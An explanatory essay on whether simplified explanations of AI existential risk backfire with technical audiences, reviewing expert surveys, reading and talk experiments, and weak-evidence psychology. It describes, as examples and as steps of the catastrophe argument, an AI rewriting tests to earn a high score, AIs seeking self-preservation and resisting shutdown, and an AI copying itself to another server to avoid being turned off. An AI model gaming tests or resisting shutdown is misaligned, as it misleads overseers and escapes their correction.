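# When simple explanations of AI risk backfire with technically skilled audiences

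## What does it mean for an explanation of AI risk to backfire?

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. This claim is called AI risk, or existential risk from AI, and the people who hold it often explain it with a short argument or an analogy. A common argument is that humans dominate the other animals because humans are smarter, and AI will be smarter than humans, so AI will dominate humans. An engineer who hears this for the first time may object that elephants are much smarter than beetles but do not dominate them. Both the argument and the objection appear in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list that Katja Grace and Nathan Young compiled in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

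The objection is fair, but it weakens the short version the engineer heard more than the version on the list. Only the listed version, by Grace and Young, attributes human dominance to coordination as well as thinking, and elephants do not organize by the million to build things.

Some critics, including people who worry about AI themselves, say that simplifications like this lead engineers and scientists to dismiss the whole subject. Checking that claim requires background on what the engineer is dismissing and a definition of "backfire" that distinguishes explanations that do harm from those that merely fail.

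### How developers train an AI system

A modern AI system such as a chatbot is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. They start out random, and developers then run the network over an enormous quantity of text, at each point having it predict the next fragment of a word. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For every parameter, the training software works out which small change would reduce the loss, and it nudges all of them in that direction at once:

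$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for a small step size. Developers repeat this step many times, and the procedure is called gradient descent.

The resulting network is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. They first have it imitate examples of good answers. Then it produces its own answers, which receive scores from people, from a second network that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Gradient descent again adjusts the parameters, this time to make high-scoring answers more likely.

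All of this scoring applies to behavior. If a coding system earns a high score whenever the tests pass, it can earn that score by writing correct code or by rewriting the tests without the scorer noticing. Two networks could also behave identically on everything in training and differently on something new. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers did not intend. People who know the training procedure well disagree about how often it produces misalignment, and many technical objections to AI risk are really about this question.

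### The usual case for catastrophe

Grace and Young's list begins with an argument about "competent non-aligned agents", which is the closest thing the field has to a standard case. With one step spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that act as agents, meaning that the systems pursue goals without someone directing each move.
2. Developers will not work out how to give these agents goals compatible with human welfare.
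3. Developers will build or select the agents for competence, so the agents will be very good at getting what they pursue.
4. Agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation, and highly competent ones would obtain them at people's expense.
5. AI systems will therefore end up controlling most of what happens, and the outcome will be bad for humans.

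Grace and Young go directly from competence to power. Many other versions fill that gap with instrumental convergence, the thesis in step 4.

Each step has its doubters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, which amounts to denying step 1. 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, and anyone who believes this has little reason to accept step 4. Grace and Young raise an objection to the whole chain, which is that the same argument seems to apply equally well to corporations, which are competent, pursue goals of their own and have not ended the world.

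Many of Field's experts were also unfamiliar with the vocabulary. In the paper's table of results, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the term. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it at all, which contradicts the table.) So a speaker who skips step 4 because it seems obvious may leave out the one step that is new to a machine learning researcher.

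Here, a toy argument is an argument, thought experiment or model that deliberately leaves out most features of real systems. The argument from smarter animals, for example, leaves out training, goals and off switches. The numbered case is less of a toy, but it doesn't mention gradient descent either. A technical audience means people trained in machine learning, computer science, engineering, mathematics or the natural sciences. This includes both chemists and people who train language models for a living, and there is no reason to expect them to object to the same sentence.

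### Four things that can happen to one listener

An explanation backfires when it leaves its audience less convinced, or less willing to hear more, than they would have been without it. This definition is narrower than the word's everyday meaning.

Suppose an engineer puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, and reading a careful technical paper a month from now would raise this to 12%. Before the engineer reads the paper, a friend tries the argument about smarter animals. The invented numbers below show how the possible outcomes differ.

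| Outcome of the toy argument | Before | Right after | After the careful paper | Backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The friend says nothing) | 5% | 5% | 12% | |
| No change of mind | 5% | 5% | 12% | No |
| Lower belief in the conclusion | 5% | 3% | 7% | Yes |
| Refusal to hear more | 5% | 5% | 5%, paper unread | Yes |
| Resistance to better arguments | 5% | 5% | 6% | Yes |

Going from 5% to 12% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. Applying the same factor to an engineer who starts at 3% gives roughly 7%, assuming the paper affects them as strongly as it normally would.

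If the friend's argument doesn't change the engineer's mind, the engineer has only lost a few minutes. In the other cases, the engineer ends up below the 12% they would have reached if the friend had said nothing. This happens in different ways, only one of which is visible on the day. Right after the conversation, the engineer who shrugged, the one who has decided never to read about the subject again, and the one who will discount the careful paper all give the same answer, 5%, so a questionnaire would count all three as unmoved.

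### Rejecting a bad argument is not a mistake

The engineer may still have reasoned well. "Smoking is dangerous because smoke is grey" is a worthless argument for a true conclusion, and a listener is right to reject it. The engineer with the elephants has likewise found a real gap between intelligence and dominance, and keeping the estimate at 5% afterwards is reasonable.

Even a drop to 3% can be reasonable. If a listener assumed that the people sounding the alarm had a strong argument, and then finds their best-known one weak, the listener has learned something about the case for AI risk (psychologists call a related pattern the weak evidence effect). The conclusion may also be false, in which case the engineer who lowered their estimate moved closer to the truth. An explanation backfires when it moves its audience away from the conclusion the speaker wanted them to reach, whether or not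 that conclusion is true. It would be a mistake to go from "this argument fails" to "every argument for this fails", but someone has to show that a given skeptic made it.

### What AI researchers believe now

How far an explanation can lower someone's belief in AI risk depends on where that belief starts. The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. On the most general version of the extinction question, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. These answers are now three years old but remain the benchmark.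 In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with them.

Critics dispute what the 5% means. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. His objection, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that asking for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace answers a different criticism, that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That is good evidence against this second criticism but a weaker answer to Dietterich's, because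 people who have never considered a question might enter a small round number just because the survey asked for one.

A University College London survey avoided the problem by asking an open question. In the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025), the team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, counted 3,718 answers, of which 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment or control, and 10.6% malicious use. Karanam reads this as a corrective to talk of extinction. But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still worry most about criminals, who are already a threat.

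More recent evidence points to more concern, but none of it repeats the 2023 question on a comparable sample:

- In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in the study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to bring catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. Catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is a long way short of extinction.
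- In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development outruns people's ability to understand or control it. Signatures show that many insiders are worried and give no idea how many are not.
- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a view about policy, and one can hold it for reasons other than extinction.

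So the typical technical listener's estimate of the risk probably starts above zero, and has probably risen since 2023 by an unknown amount. The spread of estimates matters as much as the middle. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0% in 2023. No argument can lower an estimate of 0%, so with these listeners backfire could only show up as a refusal to read on or as resistance later.

### What a proper test needs

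A test of backfire needs a comparison group of people randomly assigned to read something unrelated or nothing at all. Without one, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the news. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, publicly gave a personal estimate above 10% for human extinction within a decade. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects this estimate and several higher ones from other researchers. A trial that measured beliefs in August and again in October would also have picked up any effect of those statements. If an explanation's readers kept their estimate of the risk at 5% while the comparison group's rose from 5% to 8%, the explanation would have backfired, but a before-and-after comparison of its readers alone would show no change.

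Measuring each person's belief beforehand is still worthwhile because researchers disagree so widely. By Kauk's figures, the standard deviation of their 2023 answers was 23 percentage points. Suppose a bad explanation lowers the average estimate by three points. With that much spread, a trial that only asked afterwards would need roughly 920 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces this to about 330. Both numbers are large for a population that mostly ignores surveys. Grace and colleagues paid their respondents and sent many reminders, and 15% replied.

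The participants also have to be experts, since interested outsiders may start with very different estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%. A talk's effect on someone with that estimate is poor evidence of how it would affect an engineer who puts the chance at 5% and did not choose to attend.

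Finally, researchers have to return to the participants weeks later with a better argument and see whether they read it and whether it changes their views. Offering further reading and counting who opens it would measure refusal more directly than asking people how interested they are. Field's survey had several of these features. It randomly assigned experts to one of four texts, including a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction, and collected ratings before and after. But it had 111 respondents, or about 28 per text.

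## What happened when experts were shown the case for AI risk?

Apart from tests on the public and on forecasters, three studies come closest to the test just described. Machine learning researchers rated introductions to AI safety in 2022, Field's experts answered questions before and after reading a short text, and the audience of the Harvard event estimated the risk before and after it. These studies show that researchers like some explanations better than others, and that a talk can raise the estimates of people new to the subject. They don't establish that any explanation made experts less worried, put them off the subject or made them resist better arguments later, but they were too small or too short to detect most of these effects.

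### What researchers like to read

Some introductions to AI risk are popular mainly with people who already worry about it. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) checked whether machine learning researchers also like such introductions. They randomly selected authors from three major machine learning conferences, and about 28 of them went through eight pieces, roughly three and a half hours of material. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

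The experts' favorite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on different ways of thinking about future AI systems. Next came a talk in which Gates described interviews with around 100 AI researchers, and an essay by Sam Bowman for people who work on language processing. Work by John Schulman and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle, followed by Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked lowest.

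The researchers preferred technical pieces by their colleagues and disliked philosophical ones. Gates and Burns think the bottom three pieces are great, and report that effective altruists do too. (Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI.) So people may choose badly when they pick a piece to send to a skeptical colleague.

The exact order is less reliable than the general pattern. One commenter on the study put the average liking score at 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2, and calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large 29% of the time. That calculation assumes that different people rated each author, when in fact the same people rated both. This makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but if their two ratings correlate at 0.5, the gap is still only 1.5 standard errors.

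It is also unclear what the researchers based their preferences on. In written comments they asked for empirical evidence and for more from AI researchers, and they disliked speculation, philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk. A better writer could supply evidence and cut the philosophy, but an honest explanation of existential risk has to focus on it, so that complaint is about the subject itself. Steinhardt's series mostly avoids the subject. Another commenter pointed out that the series spends little time on AI risk, most of it in part of the last post.

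Gates's talk is a counterexample, since it is about arguments for AI risk and still came second. The raters knew that Gates was running the survey, though Gates says they seemed happy to criticize. They also saw the other authors' names, and a researcher who trusts Steinhardt as a colleague might have liked the same posts less if a philosopher had written them.

Above all, Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone's estimate of the risk had changed. A researcher could dislike Carlsmith's talk and still raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 8%, or enjoy Steinhardt's posts and stay at 5%. The study was also a pilot, and it is four years old. In 2022, researchers had much more reason to call AI agents speculative than they do today.

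### Whether a short text changes their minds

Field did measure beliefs. The experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale, then spent up to five minutes on a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. The four passages were:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the worry about misalignment, from a piece that Gates and Burns had also used
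- Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline

After reading the passages, the experts were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four, whereas the 2022 raters had put it in the middle of their list, so how good an explanation looks depends partly on what else the audience is reading.

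Field takes the lack of movement as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews, and suggests that people may get defensive. The sample is too small to support this. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, which leaves about 22 per passage. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. Suppose that people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8. A comparison of two passages then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

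$$2.8 \times 1.19 \times \sqrt{1-0.8^2} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{22}+\tfrac{1}{22}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points.}$$

That is more than a third of the gap between the academics in the sample and the AI safety researchers, and five minutes of reading is very unlikely to have had so large an effect. The experiment makes a collapse in concern unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest shift in either direction.

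The written comments are harsher than the ratings. Field asked what readers found most implausible or problematic, and one replied, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", adding that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to do this. This reader said that, by the same logic, Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, a distance far below the size of any particle. Another was reminded of Ray Kurzweil's books, which this reader said predict human-level intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. A third saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

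These comments (probably about Aschenbrenner's passage) are the best examples in the three studies of what the critics describe, which is experts responding with contempt to a shortcut their training has taught them to distrust. But the question invited complaints, and the paper prints only a selection of the answers. It also doesn't connect the comments to the ratings. The person who scoffed at the graph may have thought the risk was just as overstated before seeing it.

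### Whether a talk does

The Harvard event produced clearer shifts, mostly among newcomers. It began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning Soares, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people, who had each chosen one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

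| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average shift (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 | 0.002 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 | < 0.001 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 | 0.023 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 | 0.25 |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 | < 0.001 |

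Prior knowledge explains most of this pattern: people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again, so fewer of them moved. Only the bottom row of the familiarity groups looks like backfire, because nobody there moved up and two people moved down.

Two people lowering their answers is weak evidence. If those who changed their answers were equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time, hence the p-value of 0.25. Two people each dropping one range in the middle of the scale is enough to produce the average fall of 4 points, and a private estimate would only have to go from 41% to 39% to drop one range. The lack of upward movement is only slightly stronger evidence. If experts moved up as often as the people who had heard a great deal, a group of ten would still contain no upward movers about 8% of the time.

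The word "expert" is also misleading. Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard or read about arguments that AI could be an existential risk, and "expert level" was the highest answer. A philosopher or a campaigner could truthfully choose it, while an engineer who trains language models might not. Kestin and Soares also asked this only after the event, when people had just compared what they knew with an hour of discussion.

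Even if the two downward shifts were real, Soares's explanation may not have caused them. Kestin had asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with points like this. If so, the two people lowered their estimates because they heard a good counterargument, not because the explanation backfired.

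There was no comparison group. Outside news is less of a concern than in a study that runs for months, because the event lasted only one evening. But an audience at an unrelated talk would have shown how often people change their answer just because they are asked the same question twice. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people also know which answer the speaker would like. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure without removing it. Another weakness is that the speaker and the moderator evaluated the event themselves.

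*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a much larger exchange of arguments. Its 272 experts rated risks over three rounds, explained their ratings, saw each other's reasons and could then revise. This process is a sensible way to remove disagreements caused by misread definitions, but it doesn't test the case for AI risk, because the reasons concerned 24 different risks and no separate group rated them without seeing anyone's reasons.

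The experts in the study had to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems on a scale that had no category for harm to AI systems. Several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgment about how much the risk mattered. A low rating can therefore mean that the question made little sense to the expert.

### Whether skeptics just don't know the arguments

If most experts have never seen the full case for AI risk, they may have judged only a simplified version. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence is correlational. Certain beliefs tend to occur together, and experts who hold them tend to know less of the field's vocabulary.

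Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect drives toward self-preservation to emerge and think researchers should be concerned. The table gives average agreement before the reading, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

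| Statement | Cluster | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | Tool | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
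| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The last column probably describes seven people, since every average in it is a whole number of sevenths, so these comparisons are tentative. Academics and safety researchers are 1.6 points apart on the off switch but less than 0.4 apart on self-preservation. Academics may already half accept that an AI system might resist being turned off, but they seem to doubt that it would succeed. Explaining to them at length why it might resist may therefore not address their main doubt.

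An expert can also think the risk is overstated and still take the subject seriously. Of all the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both. An explanation could make such a person more likely to call the risks overstated without making them less willing to read another paper on the subject.

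The claim about ignorance rests largely on a correlation. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to call the risk overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squared, that is about 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The experts were also less ignorant than Field's abstract suggests. According to the body of the paper, the 21% mentioned in the abstract are only those who said they knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it.

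A correlation like this would appear even if ignorance had no effect on belief. People who start to worry about AI risk read about it and learn the vocabulary, while people who find the idea silly have no reason to.

The way the sample was recruited would also produce a correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, and they know the term and worry about the risk as part of their job. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, on a scale from 0 to 4, and familiarity had no connection with belief among everyone else, the correlation across the whole sample would still be around −0.15 to −0.2. That is most of what Field found. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show how much of the correlation remains.

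Not knowing a term is also different from not knowing the idea. Although 63% of the experts had at most heard the words "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Many of them had evidently accepted something close to the idea without its name. (The match isn't exact, because instrumental convergence says that such behavior would be useful for almost any goal, while the statement says only that the drives will appear.)

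The experts disagreed even about who was mistaken. When Field asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, another the belief that catastrophe is impossible, and a third the belief that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly. More information about the field might reduce their disagreement, but only an experiment that gave them that information could show this. In the closest attempt so far, a group of about 22 read Russell's passage.

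### The experts who left or never came

A study of people who agreed to take part can easily miss those who refuse to hear more. Some of the 24 respondents who never got past the reading in Field's study may have quit because the passage annoyed them, or they may have run out of time. The paper doesn't report which passages they had received. If many more people had quit during Aschenbrenner's scenario than during the WIRED article, that would be better evidence of backfire than anything in the ratings. At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first poll did not answer the second, and nobody knows how many of them had walked out.

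Far more people never started, since about 980 of the 1,090 people Field emailed did not respond. If the subject put off 5% of those 980, that would be 49 people, more than half the number who finished the reading. Field acknowledges that skeptics may have been less likely to respond.

At least one expert, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey because of its framing. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks that once people grant that assumption, almost any answer they give can support an alarming conclusion.

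Dietterich rejected a questionnaire, not an explanation of AI risk. He liked some of the questions but wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead, so he might well read a good one. Still, his refusal suggests that these samples are missing experts who share his objection. An experiment that opens by asking people to imagine superhuman AI would probably lose those experts before showing them anything, and its results would then describe the reactions of people who don't mind the premise.

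An expert can react this way and still complete the survey, and the answers may not show the objection. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the same survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasized "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. His answers are presumably still in the data.

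On the other hand, people often ignore an invitation for reasons unrelated to its topic. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was also invited and didn't take part, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. AI Impacts obscured the topic in its invitation, so most of the people who ignored it were probably not objecting to the subject. This doesn't apply to people like Dietterich, who read the questions before deciding.

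None of these studies tested whether a bad explanation makes experts resist a better one later. Field and Kestin and Soares stopped measuring once the reading or the talk was over. Gates and Burns unintentionally ran a partial test, because all their raters went through the pieces in the same order. Carlsmith's talk, the least popular of the eight, was fourth in that order. The next two pieces, by Cotra and Christiano, also ranked in the bottom three, which could mean the talk had put people off the whole subject. But Gates's talk, which came next, was the second most popular. If half the raters had skipped Carlsmith's talk, comparing the two groups' scores for the last four pieces would have shown whether it did any damage.

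## Why can a weak argument lower belief in its conclusion?

The studies of experts were too small to show whether a bad explanation lowers anyone's estimate of AI risk. Psychologists have more evidence about weak arguments in general, but it comes from students and online volunteers and concerns subjects like elections, final exams and the length of sticks. This evidence suggests several ways a toy argument could leave an engineer less worried, and these call for different remedies.

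### Good news that lowers a forecast

About a month before the 2010 US midterm elections, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, then psychologists at Brown University, asked 98 people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. Some of them first read that Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race in Colorado, had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper. A separate group agreed that this was slightly good news for the Republicans. But people who read it put the chance of a Republican win at 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for those who hadn't read it, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013).

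The difference also affected people's choices about money. In *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011), everyone could choose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if the Republicans won. People who had read about the endorsement chose the gamble less often.

A 2011 Brown University paper reports similar results on other subjects. Mentioning a $250 tax credit for hybrid and electric cars lowered people's estimates of how likely such cars were to make up a fifth of the US fleet by 2025. Hearing that a fridge had lost power for 30 minutes made people less willing to bet that the milk inside would spoil. These are examples of the weak evidence effect, a form of backfire in which a fact that mildly supports a claim lowers belief in it.

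Fernbach and Sloman think a weak argument can lower belief in its conclusion because it narrows people's focus too much. People who hear about one cause think about that cause and neglect the others, while people who aren't given a cause come up with their own reasons, which are probably better.

Something similar could happen with AI. An engineer asked how likely an AI catastrophe is might think of hacked power grids, autonomous weapons and companies cutting corners. But if they first hear a story in which an AI system copies itself to another server to avoid being turned off, they may estimate the chance of that story alone and give a lower answer, even though the story supports the conclusion. On this account, though, a toy argument lowers belief only in people who would otherwise have thought of something more convincing, so it would not have this effect on a researcher who has never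 considered how AI could go badly wrong.

The participants in the election experiment were ordinary Democrats, Republicans and independents. Sloman thinks scientists and investors can weigh several pieces of evidence properly if they have enough incentive, but added that "you'd be surprised."

### Faint praise

Another explanation is that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online post about the Brown experiments, pointed out that a credit of only $250 suggests Congress doesn't much care about electric cars. Other commenters made the more general point that someone who wants to convince you will usually give you their best evidence, so if that evidence is weak, there is probably nothing stronger.

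A familiar example is a reference letter that says only that James is polite and punctual. Both are good qualities, but the reader expects the referee to praise James's work if they can, and so concludes from the omission that he is bad at the job. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, argue that this is an inference from critical missing evidence, and that a version of Bayes' theorem can accommodate it.

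The inference depends on who wrote the letter. If the writer only knows James from the bus, the letter isn't evidence about James's work, because the writer knew nothing about it to leave out. So the same toy argument should lower belief more when it comes from a leading AI safety researcher than when it comes from a friend who has read one article and may not know the better arguments. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI risk, and it conflicts with the usual advice to find the most credible speaker.

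Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the idea with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. The judge knows these rules and what each contestant is trying to prove.

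Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is weak evidence for "longer", since six is more than five. If all lengths are equally likely, it raises the chance that the average exceeds five inches from 50% to about 58%. But a judge who is certain that the contestant picked the longest stick knows that the other four are shorter than six inches, so the chance falls to about 4%. Even a seven-inch stick would lower the chance from 50% to about 29%.

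Barnett and colleagues express this reasoning with Bayes' rule:

$$P_L(w \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here $w$ is the state of the world (the five sticks), $u$ is what the speaker chooses to show, $P(w)$ is how likely the listener thought $w$ was beforehand, and $P_S(u \mid w)$ is the listener's estimate of how likely this speaker would be to show $u$ if $w$ were true. A listener who takes evidence at face value only asks whether $u$ is consistent with $w$, while a more suspicious listener asks why the speaker chose to show $u$.

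In the experiment, 723 online participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show from a sample set, and then played the judge. About two thirds expected the contestant to show the most favorable stick. When these people saw a weak one, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 out of 100, well below the neutral 50. The other third expected contestants to hold something back, and their average was 50.1, so the weak stick didn't persuade them either. Only people who expected the strongest evidence showed a weak evidence effect, and even their belief fell much less than it logically could have.

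Participants' own expectations determined their group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Barnett and colleagues tried to rule this out with attention checks and written explanations, and they suggest that a better test would train people to expect stronger or weaker evidence. Their model that used each person's expectations fit the data only slightly better than models that left out the speaker.

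This explanation also conflicts with the earlier work. According to the Brown paper's abstract, its second experiment ruled out the possibility that readers take weak evidence as a sign that no stronger evidence exists. Barnett and colleagues reply that the two kinds of explanation are compatible but apply under different conditions. A psychologist handing out a questionnaire has no obvious stake in the midterms, so readers have little reason to ask why the questionnaire mentions Ryan Frazier. Someone warning an engineer about AI is openly trying to persuade, like a contestant in the game. The engineer may therefore be more likely to infer that stronger evidence is missing than the Brown result alone would suggest.

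A weak argument can lower belief even when the speaker has no agenda. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that a perfectly rational observer can lose confidence after seeing weak evidence if researchers report only their successes. When a better experiment would have been easy to do, a weak published result suggests that someone tried the better one and it failed. Engineers therefore have more reason to be suspicious of thought experiments about AI now than they had in 2010. Nobody could test a capable AI agent then, so a thought experiment might have been the best evidence available. Today anyone can run such an agent, and an engineer may wonder why the speaker has presented no results.

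### A worked example for AI risk

Invented numbers show how large this penalty could be. Suppose an engineer puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A friend gives a toy argument that is 1.2 times as likely to sound right if the risk is real as it is if the risk is not. At face value, the argument multiplies the odds by 1.2:

$$0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.30, \quad \text{which is a probability of } 23\%.$$

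Now suppose the engineer thinks that an advocate would have a strong argument with probability 0.7 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it isn't, and would certainly use it. The friend gave only a weak argument, so the friend must not have a strong one. The probability of that is 0.3 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it isn't, so the odds become

$$0.30 \times \frac{0.3}{0.8} = 0.1125, \quad \text{which is a probability of } 10\%.$$

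The engineer's estimate has halved without any mistake in reasoning. A strong argument would have raised it from 20% to about 47%. Someone who would raise their estimate that much on hearing a strong argument has to lower it on learning that there isn't one.

But people who know better arguments often give the simple one anyway, because they are at a party or because they think it is all the listener wants. Let $q$ be the probability that a speaker with a strong argument uses the simple version regardless. The odds are then

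$$0.30 \times \frac{0.3 + 0.7q}{0.8 + 0.2q}.$$

| How often speakers with a strong argument give the simple one | Engineer's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| 50% of the time | 18% |
| 69% of the time | 20% |
| 90% of the time | 22% |
| Always | 23% |

With these numbers, the toy argument backfires unless the engineer thinks speakers hide their better arguments at least 69% of the time. At 90%, the penalty almost disappears.

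The result also depends heavily on the 0.7 and the 0.2. An engineer who thinks clever people can produce a strong-sounding argument for anything might replace the 0.2 with 0.6. Never hearing a strong argument would then lower the estimate only to 18%. The estimate also shouldn't fall by the same amount with each weak argument. An engineer who has heard ten weak arguments from worried people has already concluded that they probably lack a strong one, so an eleventh should lower the estimate only slightly.

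If this explanation is right, speakers can avoid most of the damage by labeling a simplification as one. The friend could say, "This is the short version, and it leaves out how these systems are trained. The real argument takes an hour." The engineer then learns that speakers with better arguments also start with the simple one, which makes $q$ larger. The label works even if people without a better argument would say the same thing. If everyone gives the simple version and promises more, the engineer learns almost nothing from hearing it, and the estimate ends up around 22%. A label that the engineer can check, such as a link to the longer argument, could work even better, because someone without a longer argument couldn't provide one.

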